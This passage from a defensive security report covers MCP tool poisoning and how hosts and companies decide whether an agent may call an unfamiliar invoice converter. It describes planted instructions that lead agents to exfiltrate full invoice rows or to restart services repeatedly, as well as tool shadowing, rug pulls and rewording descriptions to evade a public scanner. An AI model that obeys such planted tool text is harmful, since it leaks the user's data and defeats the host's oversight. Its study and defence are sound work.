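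Better prompts help only up to a point. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example close to the bookkeeper's in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is the right one and the file name is ordinary.

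The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
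| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The second version is close to what MCP recommends because it shows the tool's inputs, yet people using it still approved over two-fifths of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The volunteers knew that their task was to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. A bookkeeper with other work to do, who sees a dangerous request perhaps once a year, would probably miss a larger share.

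A prompt can also show exactly what the agent will do without revealing the effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that script. Likewise, approving a call to `convert_invoice` authorises whatever the provider's program does with the invoice, and the host has no information about what that is.

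Hosts should also be careful about learning from past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If the bookkeeper has approved twenty converters in a row, the host shouldn't conclude that the company is willing to send its invoices to anyone.

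Experienced users may supervise agents differently rather than less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well when a programmer can undo a bad edit, but it wouldn't help the bookkeeper once the invoice had gone out.

Automated checks are taking over much of this work. Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, improvements reduced the share of attacks the check missed from 12% to 7%. The check doesn't get tired, but it is a model that an attacker can study. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes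 changes to production systems themselves.

### The same difficulty in trust negotiation

In trust negotiation, people write their policies in advance and software makes the individual decisions. This seems to avoid the problem of tired users, but Lee and Winslett explain in *Open Problems for Usable and Secure Open Systems* that it creates other difficulties for them. Somebody whose request fails will probably not know why, and the process can seem "somewhat magical or arbitrary". Users also have to manage many certificates, although an earlier study found that most people struggled to manage even one for encrypted email.

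Writing the policies is harder still. Lee and Winslett compare the policy languages to assembly language, which is low-level code. In their example, a user wants to let firefighters into a locked building, but a careless definition also admits a restaurant's fire safety officer. A policy can also permit a disclosure that the task doesn't require. A bank may meet a user's conditions for seeing a driving record, but it doesn't need that record to grant a mortgage. The bookkeeper's company could make the same mistake with a policy that lets any audited converter see its bank statements.

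A recent experiment suggests that writing rules in advance is still difficult. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model did. A company therefore can't just give the bookkeeper a form for writing rules. Someone who understands both the invoices and the policy language has to write the rules and test them on examples.

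### Five reports to vendors

Someone also has to be responsible for making sure tools are vetted. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the weaknesses they found to four organisations, which rejected all five for different reasons.

**The host reviews the calls.** In reply to a report about rug pulls, the maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about the notification, since a hostile server can withhold it. The host is also the only program that has the user's request, the tool's definition and the proposed arguments together.

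This position is strongest when an agent finds a tool at runtime, because there is always a host. But reviewing calls isn't enough to stop shadowing, where the harmful call goes to a tool that the company trusts. The agent framework Agno can ask for confirmation before a tool runs, but as Shaikh and Montaruli point out, it doesn't inspect the description that led to the call. The host would have to start its review before the model reads anything from the converter.

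LangChain, whose framework many developers use to build agents, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server specifies it and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". There is a good case for this. A host that pins a definition needs the original text, and a library that silently removed suspicious sentences would sometimes remove useful ones, as the false alarms from Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner suggest.

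The argument is weaker for the second report LangChain rejected, which was about the framework not checking a tool's inputs against its schema. LangChain described this as "functioning as intended". Checking the model's arguments wouldn't change anything the server had sent. MCP does require servers to validate their inputs, but a dishonest converter would have no reason to reject an extra field.

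If a framework passes on everything it receives from a tool discovered at runtime, a stranger's text reaches the model unless the application stops it first. A framework could leave the data unaltered and still give developers a place to insert a check. None of the twelve configurations in the study offered a configurable list of approved descriptions, a length limit or a comparison with the previous version, so developers who wanted these checks would have to build them.

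**The user chose the server.** Microsoft's reply about its agent framework, AutoGen, was that an attacker would already have to control the server and that "AutoGen explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted". The maker of the Haystack framework, deepset, called the problem "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability". It expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, and promised to clarify this in its documentation.

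This is reasonable when a developer has selected a server and added it to a configuration file. It also fits the study's assumptions fairly well, since the attacker relies on a user installing the malicious server or receiving it in a shared configuration. Shaikh and Montaruli object that people install servers from public sources without the scrutiny this trust requires.

The argument fails for the invoice converter because the bookkeeper asked for a ledger entry and didn't choose a server, and the developer had never heard of the server.

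Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position on servers that run on the user's own machine. The policy explains that a malicious local server can already run any code, so the official software kits don't try to defend the client against it. Whoever deploys the server must isolate it by running it with reduced permissions. This accurately describes what the kits can do, but when an agent downloads and starts a local converter, it makes a deployment decision that nobody has reviewed.

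### Is nobody responsible?

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which the parties at each layer point to another layer and none takes responsibility. They add that companies end up relying on the model's resistance to attacks, which no model provider guarantees by contract and which any update could change.

The charge is partly unfair, because most of the replies name someone responsible. The software kit's maintainers name the host, and Microsoft and deepset rely on whoever configured the server. Shaikh and Montaruli also interpret LangChain's replies as leaving vetting to model providers, but the sentences they quote only rule out the library. A developer who builds an application on one of these frameworks is often responsible for both the host and its configuration, so several replies point to the same person.

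But nothing in the protocol makes that person do the vetting, and the frameworks provide few ways to do it. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists related questions as work still to do, including how to establish that a server is what it claims to be before a client uses it, and whether a change after approval should require new approval.

The NSA guidance of May 2026 gives the job mainly to the organisations that adopt MCP and the developers who implement it. It advises them to go beyond the protocol's suggestions and to treat dynamic tool discovery with caution unless they can combine it with checks of origin or authorisation. They should also:

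- apply their strictest code review to MCP servers, if they have a review process
- keep an inventory of the tools and versions in use
- prefer a local server for private data
- restrict outgoing connections to specific addresses
- log every call with its exact parameters

Most of this assumes that an organisation knows its tools before it uses them. When an agent discovers a tool at runtime, the inventory and code review come too late unless the host withholds the tool until somebody has completed them.

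Shaikh and Montaruli note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes tool poisoning in its MCP list as MCP03:2025. The entry gives companies and vendors a common name for the problem, but that doesn't settle which of them has to fix it.

### Who should approve the converter

When a developer lets an agent connect to unknown servers, a person no longer chooses which ones it uses. The company that turns this feature on should therefore be responsible for replacing that choice with a policy that the host enforces before the model reads a new tool definition. The framework's developers should make it possible to enforce such a policy, and the tool's provider remains responsible for what the tool does.

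The company could then ask a person about each new provider instead of each call. It probably has somebody who approves new suppliers already, and that person is better placed than the bookkeeper to judge who should receive its invoices. The host should write the question itself, from facts it has checked:

```
New provider:          brightledger-tools.com
Used here before:      no
Accepted audit:        none found
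Would receive:         invoice 118, company tax number
Can we get data back:  no
```

The provider's own title and description don't appear, so the provider can't present itself as the company's accountant. The reader might also notice from the domain that the firm they know uses a different one. If nobody is available to answer, for example when the agent works overnight, the host should save the request and leave the invoice unconverted until morning.

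## How much evidence a given action needs

Whoever approves the converter will have incomplete evidence, and how much they need depends on what the agent is about to do. A trial with an invented invoice can go ahead on very little evidence, but letting the converter's output start a payment should require a great deal. Several researchers have expressed this as a threshold that rises with the possible loss.

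### Trust held and trust needed

The computer scientist Stephen Marsh built an early model of this kind in the 1990s. Marsh's later textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* reduces it to two questions, how much trust one has in a situation and how much one needs:

```
trust held    =  utility × importance × general trust in the other party
trust needed  =  (risk / competence) × importance
```

The agent cooperates if its trust exceeds the level it needs. General trust comes from past dealings, and for a stranger it starts at the agent's basic willingness to trust anyone.

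In the model, the same converter can deserve trust for one job and not for another. But importance multiplies both sides and cancels out, so in this version it never changes the decision. The inputs are also judgments on a scale without units, and nobody could check whether the converter's competence is 0.6 or 0.8. Marsh presents the formulas as a framework for people to adapt, and warns that many trust models have become too complicated for the people they are meant to serve.

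### A threshold from gains and losses

A rule from the sociologist James Coleman, which James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, sets out and criticises, needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the converter is harmful, *B* the benefit if it is sound, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Calling it is worthwhile on average if

```
(1 − p)B − pL > 0,   which means   p < B / (B + L)
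```

Suppose a good converter would save €20 of the bookkeeper's time and a harmful one would cost the company €200. Using the converter is worthwhile only if the probability that it is harmful is below 20/220, or 9.1%. If a harmful converter would cost €2,000, that threshold falls to about 1%.

James objects that the rule takes *p* as given and doesn't explain how anyone would arrive at it. One way is to start from an assumed share of harmful tools and adjust it for each piece of evidence. Say 5% of converters are harmful, and the host runs the description scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, which caught 44.4% of their attack scenarios and flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Out of 10,000 converters, the host could then expect:

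| Scan result | Harmful | Sound | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| Flagged | 222 | 684 | 24.5% |
| Clean | 278 | 8,816 | 3.1% |

A converter with a clean scan passes the 9.1% threshold but fails the 1% one. Confinement can let it pass by lowering *L*. If withholding the supplier's bank details reduces the possible loss from €2,000 to €200, the converter passes again. It still passes if the missing details make the result less useful and reduce *B* to €15, because the threshold is then 7.0%.

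At the 1% threshold, scanning the converter was pointless because the agent would have refused to call it whatever the result. Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should leave the patient untreated below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first in between. For the converter, the scan can change the decision only if *L* is between about 3 and 32 times *B*. Below that range the agent should call the converter even if the scan flags it, and above that range it should refuse even if the scan is clean. For a clean scan to justify a call when *L* is a hundred times *B*, the scanner would have to catch more than 82% of attacks without raising more false alarms.

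### Why the figures are only illustrative

The 5% is an assumption. Based on Koi's first count of malicious skills on ClawHub, it would be about 12%, and *p* would be 7.5% after a clean scan. Even a correct average could be too low for this converter, because an agent usually picks from the top of a list, where attackers try hardest to appear.

The detection rate is the share of test scenarios the scanner caught, and nobody knows how closely those scenarios resemble real attacks. The rate also depends on which scenarios were chosen. For example, the scanner's check for encoded text caught nothing because it looked for two encodings, while the scenarios used a different one, a simple letter-substitution code.

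The two rates also use different units. A scenario counted as caught if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions, but the false-alarm rate is per description. If false alarms were independent, a sound server with ten tools would have about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm. The calculation therefore suits a converter with a single tool better than a server with many tools.

Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner is open source, so an attacker can also run it privately and reword a tool's description until it passes. If every attacker did this, the scanner would reject only sound tools, and a clean result would leave *p* at 5.4%, slightly higher than before the scan.

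*L* is the hardest quantity to estimate. A tool's description can influence how the agent uses its other tools, so *L* includes possible damage to anything the agent can reach in that session, as well as the invoice. The rule gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €200,000 the same weight as a certain loss of €200, but the larger loss could close a small company. The company should therefore also set an absolute limit on what it will expose to an unfamiliar provider, however low *p* appears to be.

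### How much evidence is behind the number

Two tools can have the same *p* on very different amounts of evidence. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang introduced in 1997, keeps track of the difference. It represents an opinion about a claim as belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. In *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang adds a base rate *a*, the probability one would assume without any evidence. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones:

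```
b = r / (r + s + 2)     d = s / (r + s + 2)     u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected probability of a good outcome  =  b + a·u
```

Suppose two converters have the same base rate of 95%. One is new, so its opinion is (0, 0, 1). The other has handled 100 invoices, 95 of them well, so its opinion is about (0.93, 0.05, 0.02). Both have a 95% expected probability of a good outcome, so the threshold rule treats them the same. But *d* and *d* + *u* are lower and upper limits on the probability of a bad outcome. For the experienced converter these are 4.9% and 6.9%, so it passes the 9.1% threshold even at the upper limit. For the new one they are 0% and 100%, so it passes only because of the assumed base rate.

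*Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, 2014) points out that such intervals were already part of an older theory of evidence, and that subjective logic mostly renames that theory's concepts. The paper also finds defects in subjective logic's rule for combining opinions. A company that only wants the interval can ignore most of this dispute.

The evidence the host combines must be independent. Otherwise, as *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) explains, the same evidence counts twice. If the host treated four clean scans as independent, it would calculate a *p* of 0.7% and let the converter pass the strict threshold. But if all four scanners look for the same phrases, the true *p* is still 3.1%.

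Škorić and colleagues also criticise the rule for discounting another party's opinion, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives as standard. Suppose the company's opinion of the auditor Northgate is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and Northgate reports 98 successful tests of the converter and no failures. After discounting, these count as about 15 of the company's own tests. If Northgate reported 998 successes, they would count as about 18. Škorić and colleagues propose reducing the amount of evidence in proportion instead, so that ten times as many tests would count for about ten times as much. Their proposal is sensible for an honest auditor with imperfect methods. The older rule is arguably safer for an auditor who might be lying, because a liar can report any number of tests.

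### Permission by degrees

The company can apply the threshold separately to each action the agent might take with the converter. The amounts below are invented, and the last column assumes a clean scan, with *p* at 3.1%.

| Action | *B* | *L* | *p* must be below | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert an invented invoice | €5 | €5 | 50% | Yes |
| Convert a real invoice without bank details | €20 | €200 | 9.1% | Yes |
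| Convert the complete invoice | €20 | €2,000 | 1.0% | No |
| Pay the supplier from the result | €25 | €50,000 | 0.05% | No |

Security engineers call this approach risk-adaptive access control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that a score calculated before each call should cover the action, the data or system it affects, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of delegation, and unusual behaviour. The paper identifies calibration as the main open question and recommends that evaluations report wrongly refused calls and the burden of approvals as well as attacks prevented.

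Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They found that later work had mostly stayed at the design stage, perhaps because ordinary access rules worked well enough for people. Agents act much faster than people, and a series of permitted actions can add up to serious harm. In one of the paper's examples, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service unavailable even though each restart is permitted.

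RATION therefore sets limits for a whole task. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts firm constraints from the user's request, such as a recipient or a spending limit. It also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. Each threshold is normally the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within. During the task, an ordinary program blocks any call that breaks a firm constraint or uses a tool outside the list. If the agent exceeds a threshold, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half.

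On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three it reduced the rate to 1.4% or less, and the agents still completed most of their tasks. These tests don't cover a poisoned converter, because Du and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The thresholds also measure activity rather than loss, and a single call can give away an invoice. A threshold rises each time the agent exceeds it, reaching 3.4 times its original level after three interventions.

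For the converter, a fixed limit on the total possible loss would be more useful than judging each call separately, because a dishonest provider could misuse all the invoices at once. At a possible loss of €200 per invoice, a limit of €2,000 would let the agent send ten invoices before somebody reviewed the provider.

### Who should apply the rule

Ordinary software should do the calculation and enforce the result, because the provider's text could influence all three quantities if the agent's model estimated them. A description could lower the estimate of *p* by claiming an audit, raise that of *B* by inventing a deadline, or lower that of *L* by promising to delete the data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol would likewise have such software use a tool's annotations only as one signal among several.

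RATION divides the work in roughly this way, with a model drafting the policy and a program enforcing it. The model uses the tools' declared interfaces to connect the user's limits to specific arguments. If the converter is found at runtime, the model would therefore have to read its definition while drafting the policy meant to restrain it. The company can avoid this by setting *B* and *L* in advance for each kind of data and action, and by calculating *p* only from checked credentials and scan results.

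With fixed tables, however, the software may apply the usual *L* for an invoice to a file that also contains a confidential contract. A model could detect the contract, so the host can let the model raise *p* or *L* but never lower them, just as it can let a model reject a converter but not approve one.

### Using a known tool or none

In Coleman's rule, somebody who decides not to trust stops there. James points out that they usually have alternatives, such as monitoring or insurance. In James's model, an employer can pay to monitor a worker, and a monitored worker is more likely to do the job as agreed. Monitoring could work for the amounts in a ledger entry, which an accountant can check, but not for secret copies of the invoice.

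The company may also have a safer way to do the same job. Suppose its accountant's conversion service would save €15 per invoice, with negligible risk. The unfamiliar converter's advantage is then only €5. Its possible loss rises to €215, because choosing a harmful converter also means giving up the €15. The threshold falls from 9.1% to 2.3%, so the converter with the clean scan no longer qualifies. An agent that compares unfamiliar tools only with doing nothing will therefore accept too many of them.

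If there is no known tool either, the agent can leave the invoice to the bookkeeper. That costs the company €20 of working time, which it can estimate much more reliably than the loss from a harmful converter.
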